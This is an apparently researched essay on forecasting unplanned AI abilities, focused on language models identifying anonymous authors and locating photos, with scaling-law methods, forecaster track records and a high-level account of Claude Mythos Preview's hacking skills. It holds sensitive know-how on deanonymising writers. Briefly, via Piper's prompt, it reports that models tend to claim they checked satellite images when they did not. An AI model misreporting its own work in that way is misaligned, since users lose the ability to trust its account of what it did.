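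Later researchers mostly accept both findings. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) treat some jumps as effects of the scoring method and others as real breaks tied to the loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude from the literature that well-chosen scores make progress look more regular but do not remove every irregularity.

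All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice. A model that gets half the letters of a reviewer's name right has not identified the reviewer. The important change for anyone relying on anonymity comes when models start to give the right name, even if some underlying quantity has been rising smoothly for years. That rise can serve as a warning only if somebody is already measuring it.

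### A worked example for authorship

Authorship attribution could appear suddenly even if models get better at recognising style at a steady rate. Suppose that ten million people are equally likely to have written a text. Singling out one of them takes log₂(10,000,000), or about 23 bits, of evidence. Suppose also that each word provides b bits of evidence for the true author, which means that the word is on average 2ᵇ times as likely if that person wrote the text as if any one of the others did. By Bayes' rule, after w words the model should give the right name a probability of

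p = 2^(b × w) / (2^(b × w) + N − 1)

where N is the number of possible authors. The table gives this probability for two lengths of text.

| Evidence per word | 125 words | 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bits | 0.0008% | 0.06% |
| 0.10 bits | 0.06% | 77% |
| 0.15 bits | 4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.20 bits | 77% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how much evidence a leading model gets from each word. They are plausible, though, since Welch and colleagues' small language model saved about 0.07 bits per word by adapting to individual writers.

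With 125 words, doubling the evidence a model extracts per word from 0.1 to 0.2 bits raises the probability of the right name from about 1 in 1,700 to about 3 in 4. A researcher who tested only the weaker model would probably conclude that it could not identify authors. But with 250 words, the weaker model would do as well as the stronger one does with 125. The level of capability needed for authorship attribution therefore depends on the length of the text. It also depends on the number of plausible authors. If the subject of the text narrows the field to 1,000 people, the weaker model has an 85% chance of naming the right one from 125 words.

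The calculation assumes that all the other candidates fit the text equally badly, which is never true. Piper's friends and other commentators on the same subjects write somewhat like Piper. Suppose the text provides 0.2 bits of evidence per word against everyone except one close rival, and only 0.01 against that rival. After 125 words, the probability of the right name is 58% instead of 77%, and most of the difference goes to the rival. With many such rivals, identifying the right name would take much more text. A writer's habits also recur within a text, so the words are not independent evidence. For both reasons, real transitions are probably more gradual than those in the table.

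A model's average accuracy over thousands of writers can rise slowly even if its ability to recognise each writer rises sharply, because it reaches the threshold for different writers at different times. The results of Desai and colleagues are consistent with this. In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time on 93% of the comments by the 39 users it rated most familiar, but on only 0.4% of those by users it rated completely unfamiliar. For most users in these two groups, the model was evidently either well above the threshold or well below it.

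### How the two skills have changed so far

No published study has tested author identification on the same texts across several years of models. The six models that Desai and colleagues tested on it all came out between September and November 2026, and the two-year series of 72 models was tested only on telling whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The best available comparison is between Claude Opus 5.5, from September, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November. The table shows the percentage of new stories whose author each model named, grouped by the number of Goodreads ratings the author's books have.

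| Goodreads ratings | Stories | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 71 | 0 | 4 |
| Under 100 | 39 | 3 | 18 |
| 100–999 | 34 | 9 | 24 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 28 | 21 | 50 |
| Over 10,000 | 34 | 91 | 100 |

How suddenly the ability seems to appear depends on which writers the researchers choose. In a test on authors with fewer than 100 ratings, it would seem to have appeared suddenly with Fable, which recognised seven of the 39 stories, while Opus had recognised one. A test on famous authors would show hardly any change between the two models. The ability seems to spread from well-known writers to lesser-known ones.

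Older results suggest the same. Desai and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which language models could identify famous authors from a text alone but struggled with less popular ones. Gloire and Mitra got no usable answers from 2024 models when they gave the models no list of names. By 2026, models could name some minor bloggers and Reddit users. These studies used different texts and prompts, so their results cannot be plotted as a single trend.

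Two models are also too few to establish a trend. Fable nearly doubled Opus's score on Reddit, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November, did little better there than Gemini 4 Argon, released in October. Someone extrapolating from Google's models would have expected little change, while someone extrapolating from Anthropic's would have expected most active Reddit users to lose their anonymity within months.

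The ability to locate photos seemed to arrive suddenly in large part because the public noticed it late. Many people first learned that a chatbot could do this when o3 recognised Piper's beach in April 2025. Models had become good at it before then, when few people were testing them for it. In Jay and colleagues' earlier test on street views, GPT-4o was already nearly as accurate as o1, and both were far better than the human volunteers.

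Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's Mythos models made large gains, but the later OpenAI models that Goedecke tested did worse than o3. GeoBench covers many models, but its samples are too small to show gradual gains.

### From loss to ability

Methods for predicting abilities mostly build on methods for predicting loss. Developers train a series of small models and fit a formula such as

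loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no increase in either can remove, and A, B, α and β are numbers chosen to fit the small models. The developers then put in the size and data of the model they plan to train.

The fit depends on training the small models well. Lourie and colleagues fitted such a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. The law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. Even with careful tuning, small errors grew when they extrapolated far, so they recommend small models more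 for comparing designs than for exact forecasts.

Predicting a particular ability from a model's loss is less reliable than predicting the loss itself. Lourie and colleagues report that in their earlier study, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Other researchers have found tasks on which models get worse as they grow, or get worse and then better.

Part of the problem is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The models' ranking by loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking on the benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

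Loss predicts capabilities better when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. Using the same data matters for author identification because two models could have the same average loss even if one was trained on ten times as many Reddit comments and had learned many more usernames.

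Krajewski and colleagues skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training. Their formula is

−log(accuracy) = A/Cᵅ

where C is the computation, and A and α are again fitted to smaller models. If accuracy is 1%, any increase in computation that halves the left-hand side raises accuracy to 10%. Repeating the same proportional increase raises it to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. A smooth law can therefore produce a curve that looks flat at first and then climbs steeply.

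They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on twelve benchmarks, using up to 6.7 times as much computation as in the runs they had fitted. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is much better than the 39% figure would suggest, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers used the same training recipe throughout and did not extrapolate very far. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can predict how an established ability will grow but not when one will first appear.

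### Finding a signal before the ability appears

To predict an ability that small models do not yet show, researchers need a measure on which those models score above zero. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues obtained one by fine-tuning small models on the task itself. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and how much weaker depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. The researchers extrapolated to zero fine-tuning data to estimate when ordinary models would acquire the ability. In some cases their predictions were correct for models trained with up to four times as much computation as those they had fine-tuned.

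van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead of training the model for it. They show the model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or a random selection of the words, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. In the simplest version of their law, accuracy depends on the sum of computation and help:

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

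C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The β values are fitted to results from small models given many different amounts of help. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for a larger model on the original test. The full version adds a minimum and a maximum score.

In one family of models, accuracy on GSM8K stayed near zero until training reached 10²² operations. When researchers revealed half the words of each solution, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. The researchers then used help from a stronger model and runs of up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too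 low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers concentrated on cases where some models in a family scored zero and others did not, which is where standard methods are least accurate.

Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution, rather than having it solve the problem itself. The expert may be a person or a stronger model. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step once it is given the earlier steps. The researchers combined 80 such measurements, weighting some tokens more than others. The combination ranked the 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks they had not used to choose the weights. In a separate test, they used measurements from early in training to predict accuracy after up to 18 times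 as much computation, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI had used a related idea to predict GPT-4's results on a programming test from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. It used the average logarithm of the pass rate, which distinguishes a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts from one that solves it once in a hundred, even though both would usually fail a single attempt. On some individual problems, performance still got worse as models grew before it improved.

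### Learning from other developers' models

Outside researchers rarely have a series of models trained in the same way, so some use whatever models are public. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced one such method, observational scaling laws. They summarised the benchmark scores of about 100 public models as a few underlying measures of capability, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these measures to performance on another task. Several abilities that others had called emergent followed smooth curves, which the researchers could estimate from weaker models. The method costs little, but as Patel and colleagues point out, it needs a broad range of models with scores above zero.

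In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best performance to expect from a given amount of pretraining computation. They set this boundary at the score that only 2% of models with the same computation should exceed, using about 5,000 existing model versions and over 2,000 that they tested themselves. On four of six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to models from one period held for models from the next to within 2 percentage points. In advanced mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it, presumably because developers had found better ways to train them. These checks covered only amounts of computation already used in the earlier period, so they did not test whether the boundary extends to larger models.

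The boundary is also a poor guide to how any one model will perform. Zhang and colleagues often found that, among models with no post-training, one trained with more computation scored lower than one trained with less. A new model can therefore fall well short of what others have already achieved, which makes Goedecke's result for o3 and its successors less surprising.

In nearly all these tests, the larger models already existed when the researchers developed their methods, so the researchers could have preferred formulas that happened to fit. Publishing a forecast before a model is trained would be a harder test.

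### Could anyone have predicted these two skills?

Each of these methods requires someone to choose a test first, so it could have helped only a person who had already thought of geolocation or authorship. That person would have found geolocation much easier to predict than authorship.

Photos with known coordinates have been public since at least 2008, and a guess can be scored by its distance from the true location. Even a model that recognises only the right continent does better than random guessing, so small models would have given a usable signal. The forecaster would also have needed models of several sizes, trained on the same mixture of text and images and tested on the same photos. Developers could have produced such a series, and researchers could now try this with families of open-weight models. The direct method of Krajewski and colleagues might then work if it were used to predict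 the share of photos placed within, say, 200 km, instead of accuracy. The forecaster would have to count refusals separately from wrong guesses, because refusals would otherwise look like a drop in ability. The forecast could still have missed the effects of changes in post-training, which may be why o3 did better than its successors.

Small models almost never name the right author, so predicting author identification requires a more sensitive measure than the share of correct answers. A developer could place the true author's name after each text and measure how much probability models of different sizes give it, much as Patel and colleagues do with expert solutions. This probability could rise from one in ten million to one in ten thousand as models grow, before any of them named an author correctly. Outsiders often can't measure this, because many companies do not reveal their models'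 probabilities.

Outsiders could instead give the model hints, such as a list of possible authors. A list of 1,000 candidates that includes the true author reduces the evidence needed from 23 bits to 10, and a list of five reduces it to little more than 2. Researchers could test small models with lists of different lengths, fit a law like that of van Adrichem and colleagues, and extrapolate to the case with no list. Nobody has published such an attempt. The extrapolation might overestimate the ability, because choosing a name from a list is easier than recalling it, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often cannot recall facts they have stored. With Snell's method, fine-tuning a model on signed texts could teach it about the authors in the test, so researchers would have to test it on other authors.

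An observational law would probably have predicted how well models can tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text, because scores on that task closely follow general capability. It would have been poor at predicting how well they name authors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came out a week apart and were almost equally accurate at detecting AI prose, but Opus was far better at naming the writers of the private reviews.

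Predicting which people a new model could identify would require knowing how much of each person's writing was in its training data. Desai and colleagues could estimate this only after training, by prompting the models to find out which people they had information about. The developer could count the signed texts before training and compare those counts with the results of its earlier models.

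## What do these cases say about forecasting future models?

Forecasting what AI models will be able to do involves two problems. The first is predicting a score on an existing test, such as the share of a set of mathematics problems that the best model will solve by the end of next year. The second is predicting which abilities models will have that nobody has thought to test. Scaling methods help only with the first problem, because a forecaster has to choose a test before using them.

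Geolocation and author identification mainly illustrate the problem of untested abilities. Researchers had collections of location-tagged photos and signed texts long before 2025, so they could have written tests for both. But few people had wondered whether a chatbot could do either task, and surveys of forecasters covered mathematics, programming and computer use instead.

### Forecasts of scores on known tests

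Over a single year, forecasters have predicted scores on known tests fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which people predicted the best scores by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

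Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found larger errors over 18 months. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most members of the same forecasting panel had expected even less.

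Todd attributes this partly to adding percentage points instead of multiplying. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd also gave too little weight to the faster progress since 2024, which could have been temporary but continued.

Asking about an ability in advance does not guarantee a good forecast. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

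Other reviews found overly optimistic forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* concludes that predictions about that year mostly overestimated progress, though it uses a convenience sample, which may contain more bold claims than a survey would. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo helped write. They found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest.

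Forecasters can therefore underestimate test scores and still overestimate what models will do at work. However, these are all errors about how fast a known ability would improve, and forecasters can't make such an error about an ability the questionnaire omits.

### A chimp watching a helicopter

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treated o3's guesses as evidence in an older argument about superintelligence. Some writers expect a far more intelligent system to do things that people would have called impossible, just as a chimp at the top of a tree might feel safe from humans because it can't conceive of ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Sceptics reply that humans, unlike chimps, can imagine much more than they can build. People already tell stories about starships, so a starship built by a superintelligence would not be beyond their imagination.

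Alexander wrote that o3's performance at GeoGuessr was the first thing to make the chimp's position feel real. If the comparison holds, forecasters can't list some future abilities because they have no way of imagining them.

One reply was that skilled people come close to o3. Patterson lost to it only narrowly, and a few others who tried the same pictures beat its score. Alexander objected that the pictures were too easy and that Patterson had not used Piper's long prompt, which Piper believed made o3 much better. Goedecke later concluded that the prompt did not work, which leaves only the objection that the pictures were too easy.

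Readers also pointed to Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr player with a large YouTube following, who has located pictures that seem to show nothing but blue sky. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander could not establish how selective the videos were, but he said that if Rainbolt's skill is real, Rainbolt is as far beyond other people as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimp. That would weaken the original argument considerably, because the gap it describes would lie between trained and untrained observers, and most people would have underestimated how much information a photo contains.

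Another reply, which Alexander partly accepted, was that o3 seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the water. o3 had ranked the Mekong only fourth for the photo of a brown river, reasoning that dams upstream now trap silt and have made the lower Mekong bluer. Someone who knew the river could reason the same way. When Alexander tried again in a new window and said the photo was from 2008, o3 moved the Mekong to first place, though it still chose a spot more than a thousand miles from the right one. The changed ranking is better evidence that o3 used the water's colour than its explanation alone, but a single repeat can't rule out chance.

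o3 also failed on some pictures, including the lawn and the dorm room, and on others it struggled where a person would not. One reader gave it a badly lit photo of a French town square in which different letters of a shop's name were hidden in two places. The reader thought any person would work out the name instantly. o3 spent more than five minutes on it, and over fifteen on the whole picture, before finding the exact location.

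Daniel Kang argued that the demonstration should hardly change anyone's expectations. Computer scientists have known since about 2016, when AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, that a system with enough data can outperform experts at a narrow task. A system from Stanford had already beaten a professional GeoGuessr player in 2022. These precedents show that people could have predicted a machine that locates photos, but not that they could have predicted a chatbot doing so without being built for the job. To explain the chatbot's ability, Kang assumes that OpenAI trained o3 on such tasks, but there is no direct evidence of this.

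### Cheaper, or different in kind?

Lermen and colleagues' view of online anonymity also counts against the helicopter comparison. Their agents change the cost of identifying someone, but they rely on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice.

If this view is right, a forecaster can make a useful list of things that a few experts can already do slowly, such as recognising a road from its utility poles or a writer from habits of phrasing. The forecaster would then ask what happens when anyone can do each of them in a minute. Both geolocation and author identification would have been on such a list.

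The 2026 results for photos fit this view. Anthropic's Mythos models had a much smaller median error than top GeoGuessr players, but the models and players were tested on different pictures. When people and models saw the same scenes, World Cup finalists still beat the best model tested.

The author identification results fit it less well. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for more than half of the ICML reviews from the text alone. An experienced editor might recognise some colleagues' reviews, but probably no one could remember the prose of 3,342 reviewers well enough to match this. Lermen and colleagues' argument concerns agents that look up facts about a person, so it does not cover a model that recalls a name from the text alone.

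But nobody has tested people on this task, and a model could remember more than people do while still using clues they could understand. In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues' program could already recognise some bloggers out of 100,000. A reader of that study could have imagined a machine that recognises thousands of writers, but probably wouldn't have expected a general-purpose chatbot to do this.

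### A rule for hidden facts

The reason that training on prediction can teach a model about authors and places also suggests where to look for other unplanned abilities. A model is more likely to become able to infer a hidden fact under these conditions:

- **Traces:** the fact affects what the text or image contains.
- **Labels:** the training data often name the fact alongside those traces, as a byline names an author.
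- **Evidence:** a typical text or image holds enough weak clues to identify the answer when a model combines them.

Weak clues add up quickly, as they do in author identification. With 1,000 equally likely answers, twenty independent clues worth half a bit of evidence each raise the odds of the right answer to about even.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two ways to forecast AI. Forecasters can extrapolate from past capabilities, or they can reason from basics such as how much training data exists in each field and how hard it is to tell a model whether it succeeded. The rule is an example of the second approach, so a forecaster can apply it to an ability that has no past scores.

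The rule can also be checked on facts other than places and human authors, such as which AI model wrote a text. Models differ in style, and people often post a model's output and say which model produced it. Training data contains no such posts about models released after it ends, so the rule predicts that a model trained on it will fail to recognise their writing. Desai and colleagues found this pattern in Fable 5.2, which could often name the exact model that wrote a text if that model was older, but almost never if it was released in 2026. The newer texts did contain traces of their origin, because Fable could usually still recognise the company when it was Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but Fable lacked examples labelled with the newer models' names.

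Models should also be able to date an ordinary snapshot to within a few years, because cameras, computers, cars and clothes change over time and many photos online carry a date. There is little evidence so far, but o3 dated Alexander's dorm photo to within a few years, citing the laptop and the grainy image. Anyone with a family album could test this on hundreds of unpublished pictures.

The rule also predicts failures. Criminal records contain little information about whether a defendant will reoffend, and both the language model that Ganguli and colleagues tested and a purpose-built risk score predicted reoffending poorly. A much larger model should do little better with the same records. Lermen and colleagues' system linked far fewer accounts across film forums than between Hacker News and LinkedIn, presumably because posts about films reveal less about a person's life.

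Staab and colleagues' results on Reddit profiles are harder to interpret because the scores for sex and income are not directly comparable. GPT-4 was right about sex much more often than about income. This would be expected if people mention their sex in passing more often than their income, but random guessing also gets sex right half the time.

### Where the rule fails

The rule and these checks both come from cases whose outcomes were already known. The rule may also predict many abilities that never appear. Text and images contain traces of many hidden facts, and nobody has counted how many of these facts meet the conditions without a corresponding ability appearing. A fair test would be to publish a list of the abilities a new model is predicted to have, and those it is predicted to lack, before anyone tests the model for them.

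It is also a poor way to predict when a capability will appear. The web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 must have included many signed articles, yet models still had trouble identifying less famous authors in 2025. "Often enough" doesn't specify a number of examples, and the number needed probably falls as models grow and learn more from each one. A model may also have the necessary information but fail to give the answer, because it can't recall the name or because its developers trained it to refuse.

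The rule's largest gap is that it covers inferring facts but not acting on the world. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The rule would not have predicted this improvement, because controlling a robot doesn't involve inferring a hidden author or place.

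### Security skills in Claude Mythos Preview

Computer security is the best-documented case of this other kind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It also combined several flaws in Linux into an attack that would give a hacker complete control of a machine.

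Anthropic described its tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, quotes the company calling the model's cybersecurity skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on any security-related tasks.

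The quoted phrase does not support that stronger claim. Developers train models to find and fix bugs, and some bugs are security flaws. Rathod notes that the improvements that help a model patch a flaw also help it exploit one. So the ability to exploit flaws may be unintended, but it is very close to a skill Anthropic wanted. No such closely related, intended skill is known for author identification. Outsiders also have only the company's statements about what the training included.

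Unlike the ability to name authors, Mythos Preview's hacking ability did not surprise specialists. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and made its tests harder as models improved. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, and described it as a step up in a field that was already advancing quickly.

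It is less clear how large the step is. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who tested the model for Anthropic, call it a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does equally well on a range of security benchmarks. Both could be true. Cheng and colleagues worried most that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one, more than that it could find the flaws, and a benchmark that tests separate skills could miss this.

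The lesson for forecasters from Mythos Preview is nearly the opposite of the one from Piper's column. People had named the ability and built tests for it years in advance, but the Cybench forecasts for 2025 show that they still underestimated how fast it would improve.

### Abilities that did not follow

Despite these surprises, *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports evidence that models do not pick up every skill as they get larger. The study tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with between 70 million and 30 billion parameters. On mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed between 19% and 20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the loss on those questions fell by 31%. Arithmetic did improve with size, from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that making these models larger than one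 or two billion parameters adds little on tasks that depend on knowledge.

Later models exceeded this ceiling. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and GPT-4 had scored 86% on the whole of MMLU by 2023. That average covers many subjects besides mathematics, but a model stuck at 20% on knowledge questions could not reach it. The low scores may also partly reflect how Marín ran the test, since two of the OPT models started at 44% and 50% on MMLU in another experiment in the same paper. The results show that loss can fall a long way before an ability appears, but not that the ability will never appear.

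Tests of current models on ordinary work are stronger evidence. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. It suggests that models look more capable on benchmarks because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for them.

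In November, none of six models met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and Astra 65%. A forecaster who knew only their general capability would not have predicted this difference. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's score rose 17 points between versions, while Astra's did not rise.

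AI agents have similar gaps in everyday tasks. On ShellBench, a test built around emails, calendars and receipts, leading agents failed more than a third of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, they failed to account for a child who needed picking up from school. A model can therefore recognise a reviewer's prose and still overlook an obvious practical need.

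This may be because the web contains plenty of finished work but few records of how people did it, including what they checked and what they decided to ignore. If so, the obstacle is partly missing data, and developers could remove it by collecting such records or by rewarding models for completing realistic tasks. A gap in abilities can also close quickly. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's finding that early reports of major independent research by Mythos Preview did not hold up. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Todd reports that by October of the same year, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

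### Predicting abilities before anyone tests them

Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) may be the most detailed early attempt to describe a future model's abilities. Steinhardt thought that people usually start from current models and add whatever improvement feels reasonable, which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. Steinhardt proposed measuring the rate of progress, extending it forward and then considering what might speed it up or slow it down. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini admits to having underestimated progress too. Carlini, who later worked with Lermen on identifying anonymous users, still regarded language models as toys even after GPT-3.

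This led Steinhardt to expect that models in 2030 would be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics. Steinhardt closely anticipated Mythos Preview by arguing that skill at hacking should grow with skill at coding, that models can search huge amounts of code for flaws, and that success is easy to check. Steinhardt's main error was to underestimate the speed of progress. For mathematics, Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that the 2030 model would prove more of five randomly chosen theorems than the median mathematician at a particular university, and in less time than is typical there. AI was already solving famous open problems in 2026.

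Steinhardt also guessed that a model in 2030 could work for the equivalent of several human days before it needed correcting. In an experiment described by Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of an agent for eight days and produced a working operating system. The comparison is loose because Steinhardt had a single model in mind, but the guess looks low. It is too early to judge the prediction that skill with physical machines would develop more slowly, though Fable's robotics scores suggest that the delay may be short.

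Steinhardt mentions neither geolocation nor author identification, even though developers were already training models on captioned images and signed articles in 2023. Extrapolating trends could not have predicted either skill, because nobody had trend data for them in general-purpose models. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz concludes more generally that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering, and that any fixed list of what it can do starts from a bad premise.

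Part of Steinhardt's forecast does address abilities that have no test. Steinhardt expected developers to run short of text and turn to other large sources, such as astronomical images, genomes and records of network traffic. A model trained on these might understand stars and genes better than people do, and form concepts that people lack. This is the strongest remaining case for the chimp's position, because people have little experience of such data and might not recognise the clues in it.

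Even here, a forecaster could use the rule to make predictions before training. If the traffic records include the name of the program that sent each message, a model trained on them should learn to recognise programs from their traffic. If no record links the traffic to people's names, the model should not learn from those records alone to name the person using the program.

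## How are unplanned abilities found, and can they be limited?

Kelsey Piper drew wide attention to geolocation with a beach photo in April 2025 and to author identification with an unpublished column in April 2026. Other people had seen signs of both abilities earlier. How long an ability goes unnoticed seems to depend mostly on whether somebody already has a test for it and runs it on new models.

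### Who noticed first?

A reader of Astral Codex Ten reported that a team they had worked with tried GPT-4o on GeoGuessr in 2024, and that it could already do everything that o3 became famous for a year later. The reader said that GPT-4V, an earlier version of GPT-4 that accepts images, could do some of it. The reader gave no scores, but Jay and colleagues' measurements of GPT-4o make the claim credible. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the public could have found the ability about eleven months before Piper's photo drew attention to it. They could have found some of it about a year and a half before the photo, when GPT-4V reached ChatGPT users in autumn 2023.

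A few enthusiasts had been tracking models' ability to infer hidden facts about a writer, which they call "truesight". Gwern started a bibliography on it in October 2023. The bibliography also lists a post about how well GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before o3, could tell where photos were taken.

Piper discovered the second skill much sooner after the model's release because the test already existed. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026) quotes a post explaining that Piper keeps several secret tests and reveals each one only when a model passes it. On 17 April 2026, Piper announced that a model had named the author of 1,000 unpublished words. According to The Argument, Piper had given the film review to Claude Opus 4.6 about a week before trying it on Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.6 firmly attributed it to another writer, Elizabeth Sandifer.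 Stevens repeated the experiment one day after Piper's announcement.

These dates show the delay only for Piper's writing, since earlier models could already recognise some famous authors. A secret test also becomes less useful once its owner reveals it, because later models may learn about it in training.

### Piper's GeoGuessr prompt

Test results also depend on elicitation, the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to get a model's best performance. The best-known example is Piper's long prompt for locating photos, which Astral Codex Ten printed in full.

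The prompt starts by warning the model that it tends to get the country right but settle too early on one place within it, and to hallucinate having checked satellite images. The model must then list up to ten things visible in the image, without interpreting them, and pay attention to details such as kerbs, street lights and the slope of driveways. Next it considers the climate, landforms, buildings and other kinds of clue separately. It has to distinguish cultivated plants from wild ones, because a garden rose is weaker evidence of the region than wild scrub.

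The model names candidates only after this. It must give exactly five, with the first and last at least 160 km apart, and say what evidence would rule out its top choice. Before answering, it must argue for neighbouring regions with the same features. Most of these steps are meant to keep the model from committing to its first idea.

The prompt also includes a rule for estimating latitude from a shadow:

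θ = arctan(H / S)

latitude ≈ 90° − θ + δ

H is the height of an object, S is the length of its shadow, and θ is the angle of the sun above the horizon. δ is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on that date. If a 5-metre pole casts a 5-metre shadow at an equinox, θ is 45° and δ is zero, so the rule gives a latitude of 45° north. But the rule works only at midday, when the sun is due south. At three in the afternoon on the same date, the same pole on the equator also casts a 5-metre shadow. The prompt doesn't mention the time of day, and it instructs the model to allow an error of no more than one degree, so at least one of its steps could make a guess much worse.

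Piper said that the prompt improved o3's performance significantly, but published no comparison. Scott Alexander used it on his photos without also trying a simple request, so his results can't show whether it helped. Goedecke tested it and concluded that it did not work. The reader who described the 2024 tests reported that GPT-4o became more accurate when told not to write out its reasoning. The reader gave no figures, and GPT-4o is a different model from o3, but the report is another reason to doubt that a longer procedure always helps.

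### What a failed test shows

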